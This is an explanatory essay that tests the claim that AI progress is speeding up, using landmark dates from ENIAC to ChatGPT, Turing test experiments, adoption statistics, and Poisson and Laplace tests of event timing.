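# Has AI Progress Sped Up? Measuring the Pace from Landmark Events

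## The argument from shrinking gaps

The argument from shrinking gaps is a common argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving faster and faster. Its proponents count the years between a few famous events in the history of computing and notice that the recent gaps are shorter than the older ones. The simplest version uses three events. The University of Pennsylvania showed the electronic computer ENIAC to the public in February 1946, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The first gap is a little over 51 years, and the second is about half that, at roughly 25 and a half years.

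Longer lists also describe AI progress as accelerating. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* opens by describing a rapid acceleration in AI's capabilities over the past decade and closes with an entry headed "AI's evolution accelerates". But four of its entries fall between 1950 and 1960, which makes that decade as crowded as any later one. The gaps shrink only if a reader starts counting in 1960 and skips the entry on slumps in AI funding. The gaps are then 37 years to Deep Blue, 15 more to the image-recognition system AlexNet, seven to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and one to its successor GPT-3.

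### The three events

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, filled a room with 18,000 vacuum tubes and calculated the paths of shells and bombs for the US Army. According to Penn Engineering, it took 30 seconds to do a calculation that took 12 hours on a hand calculator, which made it 1,440 times faster. Its operators could also rewire it to do any sort of calculation, which is why Penn Today's *ENIAC Day to celebrate dedication of Penn’s historic computer* calls it the first general-purpose electronic computer.

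Deep Blue only played chess. It examined 200 million positions a second on 32 processors. It was the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls, winning 3.5 to 2.5, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. HISTORY.com's *Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match* (2009) reports that Kasparov resigned the sixth and deciding game after 19 moves on 11 May 1997.

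ChatGPT is a program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language and keeps track of the conversation. OpenAI (2022) released it as a free research preview to collect users' feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. Live Science's *12 game-changing moments in the history of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the release to 30 November 2022 and reports more than a million users in under a week.

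### Pace, and three senses of acceleration

Pace is the amount of progress per unit of time on a stated measure, and acceleration is a rise in the pace. The measure must be stated because it is easy to switch measures without noticing. According to the World Economic Forum's article, the "computational power of AI" used to double every 20 months, and AI is now "getting twice as powerful every six months". Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the same two figures for a narrower measure, training computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Doubling that number does not necessarily make a system twice as capable.

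"Acceleration" can mean different things. One is that more milestones occur each year, where a milestone is a dated event that people take as a sign that machines can do something they could not do before. Live Science's list shows acceleration in this sense. Excluding its two entries for slumps in AI funding, the gaps between entries average about ten years from 1950 to 2012 and a little over three years from 2012 to 2022.

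Larger yearly gains differ from shrinking gaps in that they require a quantity that rises by more each year than it did the year before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* makes a claim about yearly gains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in the field, gives each AI model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated from results on many tests. The best score on that index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before.

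Acceleration can also mean that a quantity takes less time to double. If Our World in Data's figures are right, training computation accelerated in this sense around 2010, when its doubling time fell from about 20 months to about six.

A quantity that doubles every year shows how far larger gains and shorter doubling times can come apart:

| Year | Quantity | Gain over the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
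| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 months |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 months |

The table shows dramatic acceleration in yearly gains but no change in doubling time. The quantity after *t* years is 2^*t*, and the gain over the following year is 2^(*t*+1) − 2^*t*, which is again 2^*t*, so the gain keeps growing while the doubling time stays at one year. The choice of axis on a chart has the same effect. The quantity curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary axis, but it makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step stands for multiplication by the same factor. Only a shorter doubling time would bend that line upward.

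The opposite can also happen. Suppose the quantity takes 12 months to go from 1 to 2 and then 15 months to go from 2 to 4. The doubling time has lengthened, which is a slowdown, but the average gain per month has risen from about 0.08 to about 0.13. Two people could both read the chart correctly and still disagree about whether it shows acceleration or deceleration.

In a real example from computer chess, IBM's history of the field reports that a 1962 program evaluated 1,100 positions a second and that Deep Blue evaluated 200 million in 1997. Speed rose by a factor of about 180,000 in 35 years, which is between 17 and 18 doublings, or one every two years on average. If the pace was steady, the first doubling added 1,100 positions a second and the last added 100 million. Two data points cannot show whether it was steady, and positions per second measure a machine's speed, not the quality of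 its play. Still, the two figures allow an estimate of pace on a specific measure, which the date of Deep Blue's match alone does not.

### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument from shrinking gaps has five premises:

1. The events are comparable and correctly dated.
2. There are enough of them to show a trend.
3. Nobody picked them in a way that creates the pattern.
4. Shrinking gaps mean faster improvement.
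5. What has sped up will go on doing so.

Someone who claims only that progress sped up in the past doesn't need premise 5 but does need the other four. Refuting a premise also doesn't refute the conclusion, since AI progress may well be accelerating even if three dates are a very poor way to tell.

ENIAC, Deep Blue and ChatGPT are already hard to compare. Their dates mark the unveiling of a machine, the result of a contest and the launch of a product. ENIAC sped up arithmetic that people had been doing by hand, Deep Blue beat the best human player at a game, and ChatGPT brought a language model to a mass public. One could also choose a different date for each. For example, Deep Blue had already won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, and OpenAI built ChatGPT from a series of models that had finished training in early 2022.

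Three events give only two gaps, and so only one comparison. The later gap had to be either longer or shorter than the earlier one, so it could have been shorter by chance alone.

Premise 3 concerns selection bias, the distortion that arises when events are not chosen independently of the pattern being tested. Adding a single event can change the pattern. Live Science's list includes ELIZA, a 1966 program that answered typed remarks with canned replies, and describes it as the first AI chatbot. There is some reason to include the first chatbot in a list that ends with one. Adding ELIZA makes the gaps about 20, 31 and 25 years, so they no longer halve. Adding AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead makes them roughly 51, 19 and 7 years, which strengthens the pattern. Neither list is dishonest, but whoever draws one up can see the gaps while choosing the events.

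Premise 4 is easy to miss because it sounds like a definition. A driver who passes two villages an hour apart and then reaches a third in half an hour may have sped up, or the third village may be closer. For AI, the distances are unknown because nobody has a unit for measuring how far it is from ENIAC to Deep Blue, or from Deep Blue to ChatGPT. If the second distance was half the first, AI progressed at the same pace over both.

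Premise 5 has an odd consequence if we take the numbers literally. If each gap is half the one before, the next landmarks of this rank fall in 2035, 2042 and 2045, and infinitely many occur before the end of 2048. Hardly anyone who cites the three dates believes that. Researchers have still tested curves of this general shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) included among its eight candidate trends a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Someone who believes the gaps are shrinking but rejects the literal forecast needs to explain when the halving stops, and the dates give no evidence of that.

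### Measuring without landmarks

Tracking a quantity over time instead of counting events eases several of these difficulties. In AI, the usual quantity is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Because the problems stay the same, scores from different years can be compared until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how someone then usually writes a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones, so no long trend line can continue across the change. Indices such as Epoch AI's are attempts to solve this by putting results from many tests on one scale.

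Most such charts follow the frontier, meaning the best result any system has achieved up to a given date, so mediocre releases don't lower the line. But the timing of its rises still depends on when companies decide to release their models. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can make progress look faster for purely mechanical reasons. As one check, it also ran its analysis on scores interpolated day by day between record-setting models.

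Chess has its own long-running scale, the Elo rating, which officials compute from players' game results. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. That is 0.5 against an equal, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. The expected score depends only on the gap, so a 200-point lead means the same thing between two beginners as between two grandmasters.

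HISTORY.com gives Kasparov's rating as 2800. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points in six games, an average of 0.58, which by the formula implies a lead of just under 60 points. Six games are far too few to establish a rating, so this figure is only an illustration. On a rating scale, May 1997 is when a machine narrowly passed one very high rating, but the same scale can also be used to measure how fast chess programs improved before and after the match.

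### Four answers in circulation

People who have looked at the evidence, whether landmarks or continuous measures, disagree about what it shows.

Some conclude that progress is accelerating, and Epoch AI found strong evidence of this on three of its four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR, an outside evaluator, reported newer evidence of acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main figure: since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR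 found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

Others hold that progress is steady. A single straight line did fit best on Epoch AI's remaining measure, a set of programming problems on which each model gets five attempts and no outside tools. But those data start only about a year before the models that drove the speed-up on the other measures, so the analysis could have missed a change of pace.

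Another view is that the apparent speed-up is an artefact of the method. In a chart by Our World in Data, AI took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition, but only a few years in later fields. Our World in Data says progress in language understanding would have looked much slower if researchers had started testing it earlier.

The last answer is that progress is slowing or soon will. One reason to expect this is that developers cannot keep multiplying training computation at the recent rate. Our World in Data cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that growth in computation will most probably return to its older, slower rate in the early 2030s. That estimate dates from 2022 and covers only computation, so how much the systems' abilities would slow along with it remains uncertain.

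## Which event counts, and on what date

The argument from shrinking gaps works only if its landmarks are comparable and correctly dated. There are other candidates for all three. Several machines have some claim to be the first computer, chess programs passed a series of thresholds between 1967 and 2006, and people were typing to a chatbot 56 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The choice of computer makes little difference, but the choice of chess event can turn the speed-up into a slowdown.

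### The first computer

A "computer" used to be a person who did calculations for a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, a "computing machine" was any machine that did this work, and the phrase gave way to plain "computer" only in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The machines of the 1940s are therefore older than the modern meaning of the word, and which of them was the first computer depends on the definition.

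If a computer is a machine that does digital arithmetic electronically, the first was the Atanasoff–Berry computer. John Vincent Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry built it at Iowa State College and tested it successfully in 1942. It used about 300 vacuum tubes to solve systems of linear equations and could not be programmed to do anything else. An operator fed in two equations, the machine eliminated one variable, and the operator repeated the step until only one unknown was left. Its system for storing intermediate results on paper still made about one error in 100,000 calculations when Atanasoff left for war work.

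If the machine must also be programmable, the first was Colossus, which British codebreakers used against German ciphers. Randell's *The COLOSSUS* dates the first working Colossus to 1943, while Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing* gives 1944. The dates probably differ because engineers had the machine running in London in December 1943, but it didn't start work at Bletchley Park until early 1944.

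ENIAC was more general than Colossus or the Atanasoff–Berry computer, and it was the one people knew about. The British government did not officially acknowledge Colossus until October 1975, so a historian writing in 1970 could not have listed it. The Atanasoff–Berry computer was obscure until a patent dispute drew attention to it. In October 1973 a US federal court invalidated the ENIAC patent and ruled that ENIAC's inventors had derived the electronic digital computer from Atanasoff. One of them, John Mauchly, had examined Atanasoff's machine in June 1941, though historians still disagree about how much he took from it. The answer to "which computer was first?" thus changed about 30 years after the machines were built.

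Neither Colossus nor ENIAC kept its program in memory. To set up a new task, operators had to reroute cables by hand and set switches. *What is a Computer?* treats the stored program as the essential idea and does not call either machine a computer in the modern sense. By that standard, the first computer was the Manchester Baby, which ran its first stored program in June 1948.

Another argument for using ENIAC's date is its influence. According to the University of Manchester, the engineer Freddie Williams saw ENIAC in June 1946 and was impressed that such a large electronic machine could run without errors long enough to be useful. He decided to work on the missing piece, electronic storage, and that work led to the Baby.

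The candidates date from 1942 to 1948. The first gap, which ends with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, is therefore between 49 and 55 years, and the second is 25 years in every case, so the argument holds whichever candidate is chosen.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, became the first program to play chess under human tournament conditions, receive a chess rating, and beat a person in a tournament game. In 1983 Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, became the first machine to earn the master title from the US Chess Federation.

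A machine first beat a grandmaster in 1988, whether the credit goes to HiTech or Deep Thought. HiTech, from Carnegie Mellon University, won a short match against Arnold Denker, who was 74 and an honorary grandmaster. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world championship, in an ordinary tournament that November. Deep Thought is the better choice if the opponent must be an active grandmaster.

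Deep Blue won only the first game of its February 1996 match against Kasparov, who won the match 4–2, so most people date the landmark to the May 1997 rematch.

Deep Blue won the rematch by a single point and never played another match, so the result didn't settle whether computers were reliably better than the best humans. In 2002 and 2003, three matches between leading players and programs running on commercially available computers all ended in draws. Programs on desktop computers then won decisively in 2005 and 2006, the last time against the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. There has been no major match between a human and a computer since. If the landmark is reliable superiority on a machine that anyone could buy, its date is 2006.

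### Chatbots and the Turing test

ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, looked for keywords and turned people's own words back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. It had no model of what they were talking about. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby introduced PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoid delusions. When psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, they told the two apart only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But a paranoid patient is easy to imitate, since nobody expects one to answer straightforwardly.

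PARRY's result resembles a pass in the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to appear human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest of this kind, ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the most humanlike program won a bronze medal, but no program ever won the larger awards for being indistinguishable from a person. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge, and it convinced 33 percent of the judges in five-minute conversations.

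The organisers took their threshold from Turing's remark that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing was making a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not setting a pass mark. The proper comparison was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. Eugene Goostman arguably fulfilled the prediction 14 years late, but it failed to fool two-thirds of its judges.

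Better evidence comes from experiments by Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online game in which players talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they assigned partners at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. GPT-4 now passed for human 54 percent of the time, which they called the first robust demonstration that a machine could pass a two-player test. Real people did so more often, 67 percent of the time.

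Turing's own three-player version is harder because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported the first success in March 2025, and their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* added a longer replication in May 2026. In the original experiments, 126 students and 158 online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The models that did best were told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

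| Experiment | Language models judged human | ELIZA judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | GPT-4 49.7%, GPT-3.5 20% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025, person and machine together, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 73%, LLaMa-3.1 56% | 23% | The remainder in each pairing |
| 2026 replication, 15 minutes | GPT-5 59%, LLaMa-3.1 56% | 17% | The remainder in each pairing |

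In the last two rows, 50 percent means that interrogators couldn't tell the AI from the person. It could also mean that they weren't trying, which is why the researchers included ELIZA. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't just guessing. GPT-4.5's 73 percent is even harder to attribute to guessing, since interrogators picked it over the real person nearly three times out of four.

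The result depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 scored only 36 and 38 percent with a prompt to convince the interrogator that they were human but no character to play. It is also doubtful that the test measures intelligence. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was a real person. In the 2026 article, Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness.

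Segersven and Henttonen (2026) have since tried the test in Finnish, in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, but their judges were right in 17 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Judges who relied on language did especially badly, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With only 36 games, though, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from judges being wrong almost twice as often as right to their being right about twice as often as wrong. The study also had no weak program like ELIZA to show that its judges could detect a machine at all.

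Depending on the standard, then, chatbots first passed for human in 1972, 2014, 2024 or 2025. No version of the test gives 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. GPT-3.5, the series of models behind ChatGPT at its launch, did slightly worse than ELIZA in the 2023 experiment. That is partly because OpenAI doesn't train ChatGPT to pass for a person, and a program can be extremely useful without fooling anyone.

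### How the choice of event changes the gaps

The table below combines the rival dates, counting in calendar years.

| Events | Gaps in years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC 1946, Mac Hack 1967, ChatGPT 2022 | 21 and 55 | Slowdown |
| ENIAC 1946, Belle 1983, ChatGPT 2022 | 37 and 39 | Nearly even |
| ENIAC 1946, Deep Thought 1988, ChatGPT 2022 | 42 and 34 | Mild speed-up |
| ENIAC 1946, Deep Blue 1997, ChatGPT 2022 | 51 and 25 | Speed-up |
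| ENIAC 1946, Kramnik's defeat 2006, ChatGPT 2022 | 60 and 16 | Strong speed-up |
| Atanasoff–Berry 1942, Deep Blue 1997, ChatGPT 2022 | 55 and 25 | Speed-up |
| Manchester Baby 1948, Deep Blue 1997, ChatGPT 2022 | 49 and 25 | Speed-up |
| ENIAC 1946, Deep Blue 1997, GPT-4.5's pass 2025 | 51 and 28 | Speed-up |
| ENIAC 1946, ELIZA 1966, Deep Blue 1997 | 20 and 31 | Slowdown |

The chess date matters most because it is in the middle. Progress sped up if the second gap is shorter than the first, which happens when the middle date is later than the midpoint of the other two. The midpoint of 1946 and 2022 is 1984, so using Belle's master title as the chess event gives a slowdown, while using Deep Thought's win over Larsen gives a speed-up.

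The last date matters much less. The first two landmarks, in 1946 and 1997, are 51 years apart, so the next gap is shorter for any third landmark before 2048. If ChatGPT had arrived 25 years later than it did, someone using this argument would still have concluded that progress sped up.

Counting ELIZA as the first chatbot changes the order of the events as well as their spacing, because it puts the first chatbot before the chess victory. One could reasonably call ELIZA a trick and ChatGPT the first real chatbot, but that changes the event from "the first chatbot" to "the first chatbot that was good enough". We would then have to define "good enough" and apply a similar standard to chess.

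### Capability and adoption

A landmark can date the first demonstration of an ability, the point at which machines reliably do better than people, or the start of wide use. The usual argument mixes these kinds of dates. Deep Blue's victory marks a capability, since hardly anyone ever used the machine. ChatGPT's release marks adoption, because OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 and the new product gave the public a related model that was free and easy to use.

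It's possible to apply one standard to all three technologies, though some of the dates are rough.

| Standard | Computers | Chess | Chatbots | Gaps in order of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | ENIAC, 1946 | Mac Hack, 1967 | ELIZA, 1966 | 20 and 1 |
| Matches or beats people | ENIAC, 1946 | Deep Blue, 1997 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | 51 and 28 |
| Wide use | IBM PC, 1981 | Home chess computers, 1977 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 and 41 |

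The gaps shrink if we date events by first demonstration or by when AI matched people, and they grow if we date them by wide use. Someone defending the original argument could fairly choose the middle row, which uses only capability dates and still shows a speed-up. The speed-up therefore doesn't come only from mixing capability dates with adoption dates.

But the middle row compares machines with very different people. Deep Blue had to beat the best chess player in the world, while GPT-4.5 only had to seem as human as a student or an online worker. Mac Hack had already beaten an ordinary tournament player in 1967. If the standard is matching ordinary people, the dates are 1946, 1967 and 2025, with gaps of 21 and 58 years. Conversation has no world champion, so it has no obvious date if the standard is beating the best.

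### Whether technologies spread faster now

Someone can accept that ChatGPT's date marks adoption and still argue that adoption is speeding up. The usual evidence is a chart of how long different services took to reach 100 million users. TIME gives the standard figures of two months for ChatGPT, nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* adds Netflix, which took years longer than ChatGPT.

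The ChatGPT figure is an outside estimate. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that the many news reports all seemed to go back to Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. AI Impacts accepted the figure provisionally but argued that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster in 2016. Pokémon GO is often missing from the charts, which makes ChatGPT's record look more impressive.

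The charts also compare different kinds of user. Statista's *One Million Users*, which compares how long services took to reach one million users, counts app downloads for Instagram rather than monthly users. Statista also notes that many of the slower services started more than 15 years earlier, when fewer people were online. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans calls even the comparison with PCs and smartphones skewed, because ChatGPT is a website that needs no expensive device or new network. ChatGPT did spread quickly, but partly because earlier technologies had already spread.

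A product can gain users quickly without keeping them. Meta's social network Threads had 100 million registered users within five days in July 2023, according to the claim-checking site Lenz. Registration was easy because Instagram users could sign up with their existing accounts. The Conversation's *ChatGPT and Threads reflect the challenges of fast tech adoption* reports that the average time US users spent on the app then fell from 21 minutes to just over six within weeks. Measuring technological progress by days to 100 million users would make Threads a bigger landmark than ChatGPT.

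The evidence over longer periods is much better. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. They measured the lag from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so a short lag doesn't show that most people there use it.

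If the lag between invention and adoption shrinks, adoption dates fall closer together than the inventions did, even when inventions arrive at a steady pace. The gap between two adoption dates equals the gap between the inventions plus the change in the lag. Suppose two inventions come 30 years apart, and people take 40 years to adopt the first and 15 to adopt the second. The adoption dates are then five years apart, and someone who saw only those dates would think invention had sped up a lot.

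Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, seems to have spread faster than earlier general technologies in some respects. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States in August and November 2024. Nearly 40 percent of those aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, people adopted generative AI faster overall than the PC or the internet, but at work only about as fast as the PC. About 23 percent of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and 9 percent used it every working day.

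The comparison depends on the start date chosen, just as it does for the landmarks. Hobbyists were building personal computers from kits in 1975, six years before IBM launched its PC, and generative AI was also in use before ChatGPT. Starting from the mass-market product makes sense for measuring how fast the public takes up something it can easily buy, but it is little help in measuring how long the technology took to reach that stage.

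Use has grown since then. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the share at 54.6 percent, up ten percentage points in a year. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that adoption reached almost 53 percent within three years, faster than the PC or the internet. The latest figure in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* is 62 percent in May 2026. Of those users, nearly 90 percent use the tools every week, but only a quarter use them every day. Use at work fell in one survey but kept growing towards 50 percent in two others.

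Firms report much lower use than individuals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. A U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, as reported by TechInformed, estimates just over 21 percent for the second quarter. It also found that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, so their forecasts were nearly right.

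Longer trends in the Census figures are harder to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Poleg, who charts the series, marks a break at that point and warns against reading the jump as growth. But adoption did grow before the change. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of businesses using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

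The level of adoption also depends on what one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms use AI more. Allen reports that about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job in November 2025, a higher figure perhaps because some people use it without their employer reporting it. The United States reached wide use in 2025 if that means half of adults have tried generative AI, but it has not yet done so if that means half of businesses use it.

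## What a handful of dates can show

Even if everyone agrees on the three landmarks and their dates, the two gaps between them could easily differ by a factor of two when nothing is speeding up. To work out how likely that is, we first need a model of how landmarks would be spaced if they came no faster now than in the past.

### The constant-rate model

The usual choice is the constant-rate model, or homogeneous Poisson process. In this model, events occur at random and independently of one another, with the same average frequency throughout. Researchers who study war use models of this kind to ask whether wars are becoming rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) describes one by Lewis Fry Richardson as "stationary", meaning that the rules that generate new wars don't change over time. In *Long Waves*, a review of research on economic cycles, Silverberg (2003) treats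 the constant-rate model as a baseline for lists of major innovations. He complains that many researchers who looked for clusters in such lists didn't realise they needed such a baseline.

Events that happen at random are unevenly spaced even when their average rate is constant. If the average gap is 10 years, about 39 percent of gaps last less than 5 years and about 14 percent last more than 20. A handful of such dates will therefore often appear to show a speed-up or slowdown that isn't there.

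### One chance in three

We can calculate the chance that the second of two independent gaps is at most a fraction *r* of the first. If landmarks occur with average frequency λ and the first gap lasts *x* years, the chance that the second lasts at most *rx* years is 1 − e^(−λ*rx*). The first gap can have any length, so we weight this chance by the probability density of *x*, λe^(−λ*x*), and integrate from zero to infinity. The result is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*), or *r*/(1 + *r*). It doesn't depend on λ, so we don't need to know how often landmarks occur on average.

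The same result follows without calculus. If the first and last dates are fixed, the middle event is equally likely to fall anywhere between them under the constant-rate model. The second gap is at most half the first only if the middle event falls in the last third of the period.

The second gap is almost exactly half as long as the first. If the rate were constant, a drop at least this large would occur one time in three. By symmetry, the second gap would be at least twice the first equally often. One gap would therefore be at least double the other in two cases out of three, so a factor of two is not unusual.

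By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. To meet that standard, the second gap would have to be at most one nineteenth of the first, so ChatGPT would have had to come out by January 2000.

It may be fairer to ask how much the dates favour acceleration over a steady rate. If landmarks became *k* times as frequent after Deep Blue, the probability density of a ratio *r* is *k*/(1 + *kr*)². At a ratio of one half, this density is highest when *k* is 2, where it is only 1.125 times its value for an unchanged rate. Someone who initially considered a doubled rate and an unchanged one equally likely should end up about 53 percent confident that the rate had doubled.

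A longer run of shrinking gaps would be much better evidence. The chance of three gaps in a row in which each is at most half as long as the one before is one in 21, or just under 5 percent. The version of the list with AlphaGo added has such a run, but the calculation holds only if nobody looked at the gaps before adding AlphaGo.

### The Laplace test

The Laplace test is a common tool for longer lists. If events come faster and faster, most of them fall late in the period, so their average date is later than the midpoint. The test compares the gap between the average date and the midpoint with the gap that luck would usually produce.

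Take *n* events inside a window of length *T*, and measure each event's time from the start of the window. As Bain, Engelhardt and Wright (1983), in *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process*, explain, under a constant rate these times behave like *n* random draws in which every moment is equally likely. One such draw has a mean of *T*/2 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of *T*/√12. The average of *n* draws has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only *T*/√(12*n*). The test statistic is therefore

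(mean time − *T*/2) / (*T*/√(12*n*)).

The test statistic is zero when the events balance around the midpoint and positive when they tend to come later. If the rate is constant, it exceeds 1.64 about one time in 20. That makes 1.64 the 5 percent threshold for a one-sided test, which counts only a positive value as evidence of a speed-up.

Live Science's list of twelve moments, for example, starts with Turing's paper in 1950 and ends with ChatGPT in 2022. Those two entries mark the ends of a 72-year window, and the other ten fall inside it.

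| Event | Year | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name | 1956 | 6 |
| ELIZA | 1966 | 16 |
| First "AI winter", a slump in funding | 1974 | 24 |
| Boom in expert systems, programs built on specialists' rules | 1980 | 30 |
| Paper popularising backpropagation, a way to train neural networks | 1986 | 36 |
| Second "AI winter" | 1987 | 37 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 47 |
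| AlexNet | 2012 | 62 |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | 66 |
| Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models | 2017 | 67 |

The times add up to 391 years, so their mean is 39.1, only 3.1 years past the midpoint of 36. The standard deviation of the mean is 72/√120, or 6.57 years. Dividing 3.1 by 6.57 gives a statistic of 0.47.

The two winters arguably don't belong here, since they were funding cuts rather than advances in what machines can do. Without them, the times for the remaining eight events add up to 330 years. The mean is 41.25 years, its standard deviation is 72/√96, or 7.35 years, and the statistic rises to 0.71.

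| Version of the list | Events inside | Mean date | Statistic | Chance of a value this high at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the winters | 10 | Early 1989 | 0.47 | 32% |
| Without the winters | 8 | Early 1991 | 0.71 | 24% |

Neither value is close to 1.64. To reach it, the average date of the ten events would have to be late 1996. Another test, which Bain and colleagues recommend for general use, leads to the same conclusion. It is based on the logarithms of the event times and gives chances of about 29 percent with the winters and 30 percent without.

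Yet the list seems to speed up after 2012. If someone had chosen that year as the dividing line in advance, the chance of the last three gaps taking so little time by luck, leaving out the winters, would be about 9 percent. But 2012 stands out because the crowded stretch begins there, so the real chance is higher. Silverberg makes the same criticism of two economists who compared innovation counts across periods, arguing that dividing the data this way can select stretches that were busy or quiet by luck.

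### How much a short list can miss

A statistic of 0.47 is not evidence of acceleration, and it would be evidence of steady progress only if the test were likely to detect a real acceleration. The test's chance of detecting one is called its power, and it is low with ten events.

Bain and colleagues measured power by simulating 5,000 lists of events for each case they studied. In one set, the lists averaged ten events and the rate of events grew exponentially. The Laplace test gave a significant result in 48 percent of lists when the rate rose about sixfold over the window, in 66 percent when it rose about elevenfold, and in 81 percent when it rose about 21-fold.

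The test has an even chance of detecting an acceleration only if the rate of landmarks rises about sevenfold. For a list like Live Science's, that would mean going from one landmark every 22 years in 1950 to one every three years in 2022. If the rate only doubled, from one landmark every ten years to one every five, most people would still call that a real acceleration. The test would detect it only about 15 percent of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

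### Where the model fails

All of this assumes that landmarks occur independently, and they don't. ChatGPT depends on the transformer, which depends on decades of work on neural networks. When one breakthrough makes several others possible, events come in bursts, and a burst near the end of the window looks like acceleration.

Lists of major innovations show some bunching. Silverberg reports that the counts vary more than a random process would produce, even after allowing for a rising trend. He and Bart Verspagen tested for a regular cycle and found none. *Breaking the waves* (2000), their paper on those tests, concludes that researchers who attributed long economic waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the statistical evidence supported. By contrast, *Cycles in basic innovations* (2009) fits five overlapping cycles, of 5 to 61 years, to innovation counts from 1764 to 1976.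 With that many cycles, a good fit isn't very surprising. But if the cycles are real, a crowded decade could just be the peak of one.

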